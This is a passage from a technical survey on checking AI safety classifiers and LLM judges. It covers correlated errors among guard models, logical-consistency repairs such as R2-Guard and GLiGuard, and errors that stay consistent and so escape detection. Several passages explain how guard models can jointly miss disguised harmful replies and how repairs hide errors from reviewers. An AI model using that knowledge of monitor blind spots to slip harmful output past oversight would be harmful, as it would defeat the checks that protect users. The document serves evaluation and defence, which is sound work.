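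Two other datasets had no constraints. In one, four classifiers sorted noun phrases into 15 categories, and in the other, eleven classifiers matched recordings of brain activity to passages of a story. The method was more accurate on both, off by less than half a point per classifier, but only slightly better than its closest competitor. The larger advantage on the first two sets suggests that constraints help, but the researchers never ran the method on the same data with and without them.

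The single error rate is a limitation for safety classifiers because it combines misses with false alarms and can hide a high miss rate where harm is rare. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues found a related mistake in an earlier formula from the same line of research. The formula multiplies two classifiers' overall error rates to get the rate at which both are wrong, which is incorrect in general when their accuracy differs between labels. The 2017 paper lists modelling each kind of error separately as future work.

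### Why shared errors matter more for estimates

If several classifiers make the same mistake, the method of Platanios and colleagues tends to count their agreement as evidence that they are right. When every guard model passes a harmful message, the solution with the smallest penalty is usually that the message is safe and the models are accurate. A violated category constraint could still count against that solution, but only if the guards' category outputs conflict. LLM judges do share errors, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten of them provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

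Corrada-Emmanuel's accuracy bounds hold no matter how strongly the classifiers' errors are correlated, because the list of possible evaluations includes those in which every classifier is wrong on the same items.

| | Corrada-Emmanuel's logic | Platanios and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Each item has one correct label | Also that most classifiers beat chance and that agreement is evidence of being right |
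| Constraints between categories | Not used | Used where they exist |
| Result | Limits that are certain but often loose | One estimated error rate per classifier and category |
| Effect of shared errors | Limits stay true, but the alarm may not fire | Error rates come out too low |

### Three guard models on the same replies

In *ForeSight*, three LLM judges checked 550 replies from Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 269 received no flags, 62 received one, 60 received two, and 159 received all three. Suppose an operator's three guard models, A, B and C, produced the same counts. The paper doesn't report which judges flagged the replies they disagreed on, so the breakdown by model below is invented.

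| Flagged by | Replies |
|---|---|
| None | 269 |
| A only | 40 |
| B only | 12 |
| C only | 10 |
| A and B | 30 |
| A and C | 20 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 159 |

The guards split on 122 replies, so at least 122 of the 1,650 verdicts are wrong and the average accuracy is at most 92.6 percent. A flagged 249 replies and C flagged 199. Because of that difference of 50, they can't both be right on more than about 91 percent of the unsafe replies and 91 percent of the safe ones. If the operator requires 95 percent accuracy on both kinds of reply, at least one of these two guards doesn't meet the requirement.

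To find out which, the operator needs to know roughly how many replies are unsafe. If an audit estimated that 200 were unsafe, A's 249 flags would include at least 49 false alarms among the 350 safe replies, a rate of at least 14 percent. A would then fail the requirement, regardless of how the other two classifiers performed.

Assuming independent errors and better-than-chance guards gives much more detail. The exact three-classifier solution estimates that about 222 replies are unsafe, and gives these figures:

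| Guard | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 12% | 9.5% |
| B | 89% | 4% | 6.5% |
| C | 85% | 3% | 8.1% |

Based on this, an operator could, for example, use A to select replies for human review and B to block them automatically. Platanios and colleagues' method would estimate only the error rates in the last column, and its estimates would differ somewhat, but it could also use the guards' category flags. If B often failed to flag violence in replies that probably contained graphic violence, its estimated error rate for violence would rise.

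Now suppose 30 of the 269 replies that all three guards passed are harmful, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the guards recognises. The vote counts are the same, so the estimates don't change. But A would catch about 83 percent of unsafe replies rather than the estimated 94, B 79 percent rather than 89, and C 75 percent rather than 85. The estimates miss this because they assume independence, which implies that less than one unsafe reply got past all three guards. The two facts from the logic would still be true, but they wouldn't reveal the problem either.

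*ForeSight* keeps only the unanimous verdicts as labels for its main experiments. This sensibly removes doubtful items, but disagreement can't test the verdicts that remain. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure shared mistakes. For this operator, the most useful labels would come from the replies that all three guards passed. If a person read 100 of these at random, about 11 would be harmful, far more than the independent-error estimate.

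## Correcting inconsistent outputs at inference

When a classifier's scores contradict each other, a developer can change them before an application uses them. This method, called enforcement, can leave the classifier unchanged, unlike the training on paraphrases described earlier. Enforcement can always remove the contradiction, but whether it also removes the error depends on how the developer chooses the new scores.

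Suppose a service scores a message 0.8 for self-harm/instructions and 0.3 for its parent category, self-harm. Assume that every message in the first category also belongs in the second, although OpenAI's definitions only mostly support this. With a threshold of 0.5 for both categories, the service flags the message for self-harm/instructions but not for self-harm.

### Three repairs of one contradiction

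The simplest repairs change one score to match the other, either by raising the parent from 0.3 to 0.8 or by lowering the child from 0.8 to 0.3. A third option is to move both scores to the nearest coherent pair, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. Here, both scores become their average, 0.55.

The table compares the repairs by squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the scores and the correct labels. A correct label is 1 if the category applies and 0 if it doesn't. The implication leaves three possible sets of correct labels, and the table shows the error for each, with the number of wrong flags in brackets.

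| Scores (child, parent) | Both apply | Only the parent applies | Neither applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.8, 0.3 | 0.53 (1) | 1.13 (2) | 0.73 (1) |
| Parent raised: 0.8, 0.8 | 0.08 (0) | 0.68 (1) | 1.28 (2) |
| Child lowered: 0.3, 0.3 | 0.98 (2) | 0.58 (1) | 0.18 (0) |
| Nearest coherent point: 0.55, 0.55 | 0.405 (0) | 0.505 (1) | 0.605 (2) |

Raising the parent works very well if both categories apply and badly if neither does. Lowering the child has the opposite pattern. Only moving to the nearest coherent point reduces the squared error in all three columns.

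This is true of any violation, not just this one. Picture the two scores as a point in a square, with the child's score on the horizontal axis and the parent's on the vertical. The coherent points fill the triangle above the diagonal, and its corners are the three possible sets of correct labels. The original scores lie outside the triangle. Moving them to the nearest point of the triangle brings them closer to every point in it, including whichever corner is correct. The squared error falls by at least the squared distance moved:

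$$\text{old error} - \text{new error} \;\ge\; (0.8-0.55)^2 + (0.3-0.55)^2 = 0.125$$

The flags have no such guarantee. If neither category applies, the repair lowers the child's squared error from 0.64 to about 0.30 and raises the parent's from 0.09 to about 0.30, so the total falls from 0.73 to 0.605. But the parent's score has now crossed the threshold and the child's is still above it, so there are two wrong flags instead of one. The repair would therefore cause an application that blocks messages flagged for self-harm to block this harmless message.

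The same thing can happen with an exclusion, where the two scores must not add up to more than 1. If a response scores 0.7 for "safe" and 0.6 for "violent", the nearest coherent scores are 0.55 and 0.45. The violence flag disappears because its original score was 0.1 lower than the score for "safe". If the response is violent, the correction reduces the squared error from 0.65 to 0.605, but the classifier now misses the violence and its scores no longer show a conflict.

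An operator who wants accurate flags needs to know whether the contradiction usually comes from a missing parent flag or a false subcategory flag. Suppose reviewers read 100 messages that the service flagged for self-harm/instructions but not for the parent category, self-harm. They find that both categories apply to 60 messages, only the parent to 10, and neither to 30. Flagging all 100 messages for both categories would reduce the number of wrong decisions from 110 to 70, counting one decision per category for each message. If both categories applied to only 30 messages and neither to 60, the same repair would increase the number from 110 to 130.

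These corrections depend on the implication being true. Self-harm/intent doesn't imply self-harm, so if a message that only states an intention scored 0.8 for self-harm/intent and 0.3 for self-harm, both classifications could be right, with a total squared error of 0.13. Changing both scores to 0.55 would raise the error to 0.505 and wrongly flag the message for self-harm.

### Building the repair into training

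Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, describe the two one-sided repairs as common post-processing steps. One replaces the child's score with the minimum of the two scores, and the other replaces the parent's with the maximum. In a larger hierarchy, the maximum version gives each category the highest score found among itself and all the categories below it:

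$$s'_A = \max_{B \,\in\, A \text{ and its subcategories}} s_B$$

A parent category's score can then never be lower than a child's, so their flags can contradict each other only if the categories have different thresholds.

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz made this maximum the last layer of a neural network and trained the network with it in place. Ordinary training can fail with this layer. Suppose the network's own scores are 0.8 for the child and 0.3 for the parent, and only the parent applies. The last layer raises the parent's output to 0.8, which is close to the correct answer of 1. The parent's own score has no effect on that output, so training doesn't correct it.

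With lower scores, ordinary training can even make the child's score less accurate. In the paper's example, the child scores 0.3 and the parent 0.1, and again only the parent applies. The child's score should be 0, but training raises it because that also raises the parent's output. With ten correct parent categories above it, a wrong child category's score would rise to about 0.91.

Their solution is a loss that counts the child's score towards a correct parent only if the child's label is also correct:

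$$L_{\text{parent}} = -y_P \ln \max(h_P,\; y_C h_C) - (1-y_P)\ln\big(1-\max(h_P, h_C)\big)$$

Here h is the network's own score, y is the correct label (0 or 1), and P and C stand for parent and child. In the example with 0.8 and 0.3, this loss depends on the parent's own score of 0.3, so training raises that score and lowers the child's.

The researchers tested the network on 20 datasets. It had the best result on 17, and its average rank among five methods was 1.25, compared with 1.90 for the runner-up. Sixteen of the datasets were about gene function and only one was text, a set of emails from the company Enron. On the emails, the network's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.756, compared with 0.724 for the next best method. None of the datasets concerned safety.

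These results don't show that coherence itself improves accuracy. In a test on eight gene datasets, a network with the minimum repair added after training averaged 0.225 on the same measure. Training with the maximum layer raised this to 0.237, and the new loss raised it to 0.241. All three versions are fully coherent, so the gains must come from the training or from raising parents' scores instead of lowering children's. The test had no unrepaired network for comparison.

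The network also learns to rely on the repair. In one artificial example, it relied on the child category's score to set the parent's score for every point in the child category. Contradictions before the last layer are then by design, so a tester can't use them to find errors.

In *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021) extended the method to rules with several conditions, some of them negative. For example, a scan that shows the abdomen but not its middle or upper part must show its lower part. Safety policies with exceptions have a similar form, since an action that breaks a rule is unsafe unless an exception applies. The method finds the smallest set of labels that satisfies the rules and contains all the original predictions. Because it only adds labels, it can't correct a response labelled both "safe" and "violent",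 which requires removing a label.

### R2-Guard and its possible worlds

The most developed use of category constraints in a safety classifier is R2-Guard, which Kang and Li (2025), in *R2-Guard*, built on top of existing classifiers such as OpenAI's service and Llama Guard. It combines their category scores into one probability that a message is unsafe, in four steps:

1. The existing classifiers score the message for each category and for being unsafe overall.
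2. The program considers every possible combination of labels. Each combination is a "possible world".
3. Each world gets a value that depends on how well it fits the scores and which rules it satisfies.
4. The probability that the message is unsafe is the share of the total value that belongs to worlds in which it is unsafe.

The published system has 52 rules. In 35 of them, a category implies "unsafe". Kang and Li call these direct rules. The other 17 are indirect rules, which relate categories to each other. Every rule has a weight w, and the value of a world is

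$$F(\text{world}) = \prod_i \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if label } i \text{ is on} \\ 1-p_i & \text{if label } i \text{ is off} \end{cases} \;\times\; \exp\Big(\sum_{\text{rules satisfied}} w\Big)$$

where the p's are the classifiers' scores. The next table applies the formula to the scores of 0.8 and 0.3, with the implication as the only rule. A weight of 2 multiplies the value of every world that satisfies the rule by e², or about 7.39. A hard rule, with an infinite weight, eliminates the world that breaks it.

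| World | Value from scores | With weight 2 | With a hard rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apply | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| Only the child applies | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Only the parent applies | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Neither applies | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.14 |
| Total | 1 | 3.81 | 0.44 |

With a weight of 2, the child's new probability is (1.77 + 0.56)/3.81, or 0.61, and the parent's is 0.58. The scores are closer together but still incoherent. A hard rule gives 0.55 and 0.68, which are coherent but lack the guarantee of the nearest coherent point. If neither category applies, their squared error is 0.76, slightly higher than the original 0.73.

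A rule produces coherent scores only if its weight is at least the gap between the child's and parent's log-odds, which is 2.23 for this message. R2-Guard's learned weights average 5.57, which is enough here but not for a child score of 0.95 and a parent score of 0.05.

R2-Guard doesn't report corrected category scores, so the indirect rules matter only through their effect on the "unsafe" probability, and they can lower it. Suppose the message starts with an "unsafe" score of 0.5 and all the rules are hard. With only the direct rules for these two categories, the formula gives a probability of 0.88. Adding the implication lowers it to 0.76, because it eliminates the world in which only the child applies, which had counted as evidence of harm. If the scores had been coherent, with 0.3 for the child and 0.8 for the parent, the implication would have lowered the result only from 0.88 to 0.87.

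So the rule makes R2-Guard give less weight to a high subcategory score when the parent category's score isn't also high. This should help if such scores are usually false alarms, but it will hide real harm if the parent score is the one that's wrong.

### Rules that aren't true constraints

Some of R2-Guard's indirect rules don't follow from the definitions. One is that self-harm/intent implies self-harm. Another is that self-harm/intent excludes self-harm/instructions, though a person could announce a plan and explain the method in the same message. If that message scored 0.8 for both categories, the exclusion would lower its "unsafe" probability from 0.96 to 0.90 under the same assumptions as before. Other rules are that criminal planning implies violence, though tax fraud isn't violent, and that profanity implies insult, though people swear without insulting anyone.

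These rules describe categories that often occur together. Weights could allow for exceptions, but a weight of 5.57 makes a world that breaks the rule about 260 times less likely.

The program can also fit the weights without real messages, using a method Kang and Li call pseudo-learning. It draws random category scores and discards any draw that breaks an implication at a threshold of 0.5. It labels each remaining draw unsafe if any score exceeds 0.5, then fits the weights to these labels. This requires no annotation, but the resulting weights can't reflect how often a rule holds in practice. Learning from labelled messages worked somewhat better on the two datasets where Kang and Li tried it.

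The exact rule weights seem to matter little. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, R2-Guard's AUPRC was 0.927 with the learned weights and between 0.922 and 0.931 when every rule had the same weight, for all tested weights from 5 to 1,000. R2-Guard therefore works about as well on this dataset when the weights are so large that its rules are practically hard constraints.

Checking every world soon becomes impractical as categories are added. With 35 categories and the overall label, there are 2³⁶ worlds, or about 69 billion. A faster version of R2-Guard puts related categories into groups and works through one group at a time. In the experiments, it was nearly as accurate and took about 6 percent of the time.

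### How much the rules help

In *R2-Guard*, Kang and Li (2024) originally compared their method with an ensemble that takes the highest category score from the same classifiers. R2-Guard had an average AUPRC of 0.869 on six datasets, against 0.816 for the ensemble. In the 2025 version of the paper, which used more classifiers, the figures were 0.882 and 0.833.

That comparison can't isolate the effect of the constraints between categories, because R2-Guard also combines scores differently instead of taking the maximum. The 2025 paper therefore tested the two kinds of rules separately.

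| Method | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.833 |
| Direct rules only | 0.841 |
| Indirect rules only | 0.436 |
| Both | 0.882 |

Adding the indirect rules to the direct ones raised the average AUPRC by 0.041. This is the best evidence that relations between categories can improve a safety classifier's accuracy. Nearly half of the gain came from TwinSafety, a benchmark Kang and Li wrote themselves, where AUPRC rose from 0.661 to 0.780. The average gain on the other five datasets was about 0.026.

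The test removed all 17 indirect rules at once, so it doesn't separate the effect of true constraints from that of correlations. It may also have changed more than the rules, because the faster version of R2-Guard uses the implications to group the categories. Kang and Li don't report how many contradictions the original scores contained, or whether accuracy improved most on the messages with contradictory scores.

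Two results are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Indirect rules alone have no connection to "unsafe", so using only those rules should leave the original "unsafe" score unchanged, as should setting every weight to zero. Yet on OpenAI's dataset the paper reports an AUPRC of 0.275 with only indirect rules and 0.854 with every weight at zero.

R2-Guard scored even better against jailbreaks. Across six sets of disguised prompts from AdvBench, it flagged an average of 98.7 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the ensemble. However, AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 percent.

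The formula tends to raise scores when there are many categories. If a harmless message scored 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.05 in each of 35 categories, hard direct rules alone would raise its "unsafe" probability to 0.60, above the test's threshold of 0.5. This doesn't affect AUPRC. A fair test of the jailbreak result would add the same disguises to harmless requests and count the false alarms.

### Comparisons with later guard models

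R2-Guard is hard to compare with newer systems. *GuardReasoner* (2025), which introduced a guard model that writes out its reasoning, compares that model with 22 other systems but not with R2-Guard. It also reports F1 instead of AUPRC, and the two can differ greatly. On ToxicChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, OpenAI's moderation service has an AUPRC of 0.617 in Kang and Li's paper and an F1 of 25.4 in *GuardReasoner*. F1 depends on the threshold, so a service can rank messages fairly well and still have a low F1.

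*ShieldAgent* (2025) and *PL-Guard* (2026) develop the idea of weighted rules. *ShieldAgent* retrieves the rules relevant to an agent's action, checks the facts they depend on, and uses learned weights to decide how much each rule counts. *PL-Guard* uses a neural model to estimate the probability of facts about a prompt and response, then passes these probabilities to a policy written in ProbLog, a programming language for rules with uncertain facts. This lets a developer see whether a wrong verdict came from a misjudged fact or from the policy.

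A rule layer also has to outperform simple classifiers, which are improving. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared guard models trained on the same data with and without written reasoning, and found that the reasoning didn't improve accuracy. A small model that outputs only a label had an average F1 of 82.90 on public benchmarks. This shows that extra steps before a verdict need their own controlled test, but it isn't evidence against R2-Guard, because applying rules to scores is different from written reasoning.

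### Overriding a safe verdict

A simpler form of enforcement resolves conflicts between a classifier's overall verdict and its categories. GLiGuard, a small guard model from Fastino Labs, does this with fixed rules. LionGuard 2 leaves such conflicts in its output.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts at once whether a text is safe, which of 14 kinds of harm it contains, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies it uses. An override changes a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" if the model predicts any kind of harm. A second, optional override does the same if the model predicts any jailbreak strategy. Neither override can change "unsafe" to "safe", so they can reduce the number of unsafe texts that are missed but can't increase it.

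The table shows the F1 scores on five sets of prompts.

| Benchmark | No override | Harm override | Harm and jailbreak overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73.0 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.3 |

The harm override raised the average by 0.7 points, but only because of SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Those benchmarks consist largely of clearly harmful prompts, so few false alarms are possible. On OpenAI's dataset, F1 fell by 4 points. Since the override can't cause a miss, the drop must come from false alarms. On chatbot responses, the average stayed at 82.7 because small losses on the other three benchmarks offset a gain of 2.1 points on HarmBench.

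Zaratiana and colleagues list some of the model's false alarms. It labelled "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation and a question about the worst part of family gatherings as hate. Some other apparent false alarms are probably labelling errors in the benchmarks. For example, one benchmark counts a request for a hit man as safe.

The rule for selecting harm categories may add to the false alarms. The model normally returns every option in the list of harms that scores at least 0.5, and if none does, it returns the highest-scoring one. "Benign" is one of the options, so a harm category with a score of 0.20 could override a "safe" verdict if "benign" scored 0.19. Requiring a higher score before an override would be an easy change to test.

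The override would raise more false alarms for each additional harmful message it caught where harm is rare. Suppose a million messages include 1,000 harmful ones, and the safety verdict misses 100 of these. If the override caught half of those misses but also flagged one in 200 harmless messages, it would catch 50 more harmful messages and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

GLiGuard also has a rule that works in the other direction, changing the verdict to "safe" when it detects that a response is a refusal. Because a refusal can still be harmful, this rule can reduce the share of harmful items caught, contrary to the paper's claim that its overrides don't. The published tests don't measure the rule's effect.

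### Repairing probability forecasts

Forecasting is a direct way to test whether removing contradictions makes a model more accurate, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee, and they also used that bettor's strategy to correct the forecasts.

In their calculation, a bettor can change the forecaster's probabilities. Raising the probability of something that turns out to be true from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p), and lowering it loses money by the same formula. The bettor chooses the new probabilities that give the highest profit in the worst case. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

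$$V(a,b) = -2\ln\!\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\Big)$$

The researchers' cut-off for a violation is a profit of 0.01.

For the self-harm scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the best strategy is to move both to about 0.57, for a guaranteed profit of 0.29. This repair is close to the nearest coherent point, but it averages the log-odds instead of the scores. It has a similar guarantee, because the profit is also the improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score (the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers). The combined score for the two categories therefore improves by at least 0.29, whichever labels are correct.

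The link Paleka and colleagues found between consistency and accuracy varied greatly across checks and question sets. The next table shows some of the correlations between inconsistency and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A positive number means that less consistent models also tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Prediction market questions | Questions from news articles |
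|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Opposites | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Paraphrase and implication, the checks most like those for safety classifiers, had much weaker correlations than conditional probability, especially on the news questions. General ability probably explains part of the pattern, since the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions.

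The researchers then built ArbitrageForecaster, which repairs a model's forecasts. For each question, it writes logically related questions, asks the model for a probability for each one, including the original, applies the bettor's strategy, and returns the new probability for the original question. The new forecasts can still be inconsistent. If a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase, repairing each question with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65 for the first two. Repeating the process brings the forecasts closer together but requires many more calls to the model.

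With GPT-4o-mini as the forecaster, the repairs made forecasts more consistent on the checks they targeted. They worked best for opposites, then for paraphrases. But they didn't reliably improve accuracy or make forecasts more consistent on other checks. High costs limited the experiment to a few versions and one small model, so the result is preliminary.

This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers the combined score for all the related questions, while ArbitrageForecaster returns an answer to only one of them. The repair can improve the forecasts for the added questions and worsen the one it returns, just as moving both self-harm scores to 0.57 makes the parent's score worse if neither category applies. The added forecasts also come from the same model, so they may repeat its mistakes and give the repair little new information.

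## When consistent judgments are wrong

Consistency tests detect contradictions between outputs and repairs remove them, but many errors don't contradict any other output. If a guard model labels a harmful request and all its paraphrases as safe, it gets a perfect score on a paraphrase test, and a repair changes none of its verdicts.

A model's answer to the original item can be right or wrong whether or not its answers to the different versions agree. A test can separate consistent items from inconsistent ones without labels, but counting the errors in each group requires labels.

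### The share of errors that are consistent

In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) counted all four combinations for finance questions. They took 200 questions from each of four sets, three with multiple-choice questions from professional exams and one with calculations from financial tables. A language model wrote three variants of each question for each of up to ten kinds of change, such as paraphrasing, translating, reordering the options or adding irrelevant text. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the originals and the variants.

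Each of the 23,170 observations covers one question with one kind of change. An observation counts as consistent if its answers score at least 0.8, where 1 means they are all the same.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

The odds of an error were 801 to 1,577 for inconsistent items and 1,213 to 19,579 for consistent ones, which makes them 8.2 times as high for inconsistent items. Yet 60 percent of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) were consistent. Both figures are right because there were almost nine times as many consistent items:

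$$\frac{\text{consistent errors}}{\text{inconsistent errors}} = \frac{\text{consistent items}}{\text{inconsistent items}} \times \frac{\text{error rate if consistent}}{\text{error rate if inconsistent}} = \frac{20{,}792}{2{,}378} \times \frac{5.8\%}{33.7\%} \approx 1.5$$

Inconsistency is therefore a good guide to where to look first, since the inconsistent items make up a tenth of the data but contain 40 percent of the errors. But correcting all of those errors would only lower the overall error rate from 8.7 to 5.2 percent.

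The formula also shows that a consistency test can miss a larger share of a model's errors when the model is more consistent. If a model had the same two error rates but was inconsistent on only 3 percent of items, about 85 percent of its errors would be consistent.

The 23,170 observations come from only 800 questions, each appearing about 29 times, so the 60 percent figure is less precise than it would be if the observations were independent. The figure also varies by question set, from 48 percent for the easiest exam to 83 percent for the calculations.

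Two of the paper's supporting arguments are weaker than they look. Zhang and colleagues report that the result hardly depends on the threshold for consistency. But with four answers to a multiple-choice question, the highest possible score below 1 is 0.59, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same items. They also cite the 77.7 percent of consistent errors that had identical wrong answers throughout as evidence that the errors are stable. That is 942 errors, exactly the number from the three multiple-choice sets, where a score of 0.8 already requires identical answers, so the percentage adds no evidence beyond the original count.

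### Errors that survive repetition and a second model

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that persist when a model answers the same question again. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions, taking each model's most likely answer to a question and sampling 15 more with some randomness. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The models are now old, but if the pattern continues, consistency tests will find a shrinking share of errors as models improve.

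The researchers also tested methods for detecting errors, including one that measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. It ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82 to 92 percent of the time for inconsistent errors, but only 36 to 54 percent of the time for self-consistent errors. Guessing would give 50 percent. This result follows almost directly from the definition, since a self-consistent error has no variation to measure.

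Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did better on self-consistent errors, at 69 to 86 percent. Adding the internal activity of a second model raised this to between 79 and 93 percent. However, these classifiers must be trained on labelled answers.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B was consistently wrong. The overlap was much larger in the finance study, where both models were consistently wrong on 159 of 4,264 observations, 3.5 times the 45 that the researchers expected if errors were independent. An expected overlap of 45 implies roughly 440 errors per model, so the models shared at least a third of their errors.

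Some of the excess must come from questions that are hard for any model. The form of the answer probably matters too, since multiple-choice questions have fewer possible wrong answers than open-ended ones. When the only possible verdicts are safe and unsafe, two classifiers that both misjudge a message always give the same verdict.

High agreement can also come without higher accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from each of several OpenAI models. On difficult science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62 percent of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36 percent of those.

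### The same measurement on safety classifiers

None of these experiments involved a safety classifier, and no one seems to have published the four-way count for one. Some published results allow a partial count.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested ten models on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. For four of the models, Hu also reran three of the benchmarks with reworded instructions. On descriptions of everyday actions, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged all the harmless ones under the original instructions and 93 percent under the reworded ones. Comparing the two runs would therefore expose only about 7 percent of its false alarms, because it flagged the other 93 percent both times. OLMo 2 7B missed 80 percent of the harmful actions under the original instructions and 50 percent under the reworded ones, so it missed at least 30 percent both times. These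 are small, weak models and the benchmark is unusual, so the figures show only that consistent errors can outnumber inconsistent ones.

Hu also measured how many errors would remain if people reviewed only the half of the items on which a model was least confident, with confidence defined as the probability the model gave to its chosen answer. For the six general-purpose models, 16 to 38 percent of the errors were in the unreviewed half. Agreement between five repeated answers predicted errors less well for all six models, so using it to choose items for review would probably miss more errors.

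*aipsy-judge* (2026) tests whether models can assess the psychological safety of chatbots. Three open models used as judges gave nearly every reply a 4 or 5. Two of them caught none of the safety failures, and the third caught 2 percent. Judges like these would do very well in a paraphrase test.

There is also evidence that models make the same errors on safety data. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses for 300 pairs from a safety dataset. The judges were right 71 percent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors was 0.60. If all three were equally accurate, then when one was wrong, any given one of the others would also be wrong about 72 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right on 68 percent of pairs, slightly below the average judge.

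Counting consistent errors directly would be fairly easy, because Hu has released the item lists, labels and verdicts. A researcher could write three paraphrases of each item, run the classifiers on them, and fill in the same table as for the finance questions.

Wrong benchmark labels would be the main problem in counting consistent errors. If a guard model correctly passes a harmless prompt and all its paraphrases, but the benchmark labels the prompt harmful, the result looks like a consistent error. Most of the apparent misses in *HaloGuard 1.0* were such labelling errors, and correcting them lowered the larger version's miss rate from 9.6 to 3.4 percent. Using the benchmark labels unchecked could therefore greatly overstate the share of consistent errors.

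### Using consistency in place of accuracy

Some researchers nevertheless rate judges by consistency alone. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave LLM judges 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question. They counted how often swapping the order changed the judge's preference, and the fewest verdicts they would have to change to get a coherent ranking. When the answers were similar in quality, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed an average of 4.1 changes per question. If a correct ranking exists, at least 14 percent of its verdicts on these questions were therefore wrong.

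One of the three defenses of the approach is that the number of changes is a lower bound on the number of errors. This is correct, but a judge can make many more errors than the bound, as in the finance study.

In a comparison of 13 judges on two labeled benchmarks, the less consistent judges made more errors, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89. That is good evidence for using consistency to rank ordinary judges. But the judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general ability may explain much of the correlation. A ranking of judges also doesn't show which of their verdicts are wrong.

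Their remaining argument is that human labels are unreliable too. On the pairs of similar answers, swapping the order changed the preference 33 percent of the time for people and 25 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is unfair to people because different annotators judged the two orders, so the human figure measures disagreement between people, while the model's figure measures its disagreement with itself. The argument is also in tension with the correlations, which depend on labelled benchmarks.

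*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found the opposite relationship in a medical study, where more consistent models repeated more mistakes. The researchers asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. A model was consistent if it approved its own work when it should. The researchers then checked how often each model repeated mistakes from a collection that clinicians had confirmed. The relationship held even after they accounted for scores on a medical exam.

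This result is suggestive, but it depends on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about that concept. The link also became much weaker without one of the twelve tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges it. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves almost anything would do well on many of their tests and might also be more likely to accept a flawed diagnosis.

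The two studies use different tasks and measures, so both results could be right. Either way, evaluators need to use labels to check how consistency relates to accuracy on each new task, and check again after any change designed to make a model more consistent. Enforcing consistency, for example, can eliminate violations regardless of how many verdicts are wrong.

### How enforcement masks errors

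A contradiction shows that something is wrong with a particular item, so an operator can use it to decide what a person should review. Enforcing consistency removes that signal. This does no harm on an item if the repair produces the right answer, but if it produces the wrong one, the error remains without a contradiction to flag it.

A repaired output can also look better supported than the original. Suppose a program raises a message's self-harm score to match its high score for self-harm instructions. A moderator may take the two high scores as two pieces of evidence, although the program copied one from the other. The method of Platanios and colleagues would also overestimate the classifier's accuracy from repaired outputs, because it treats violated constraints as a sign of errors and the repair removes those violations.

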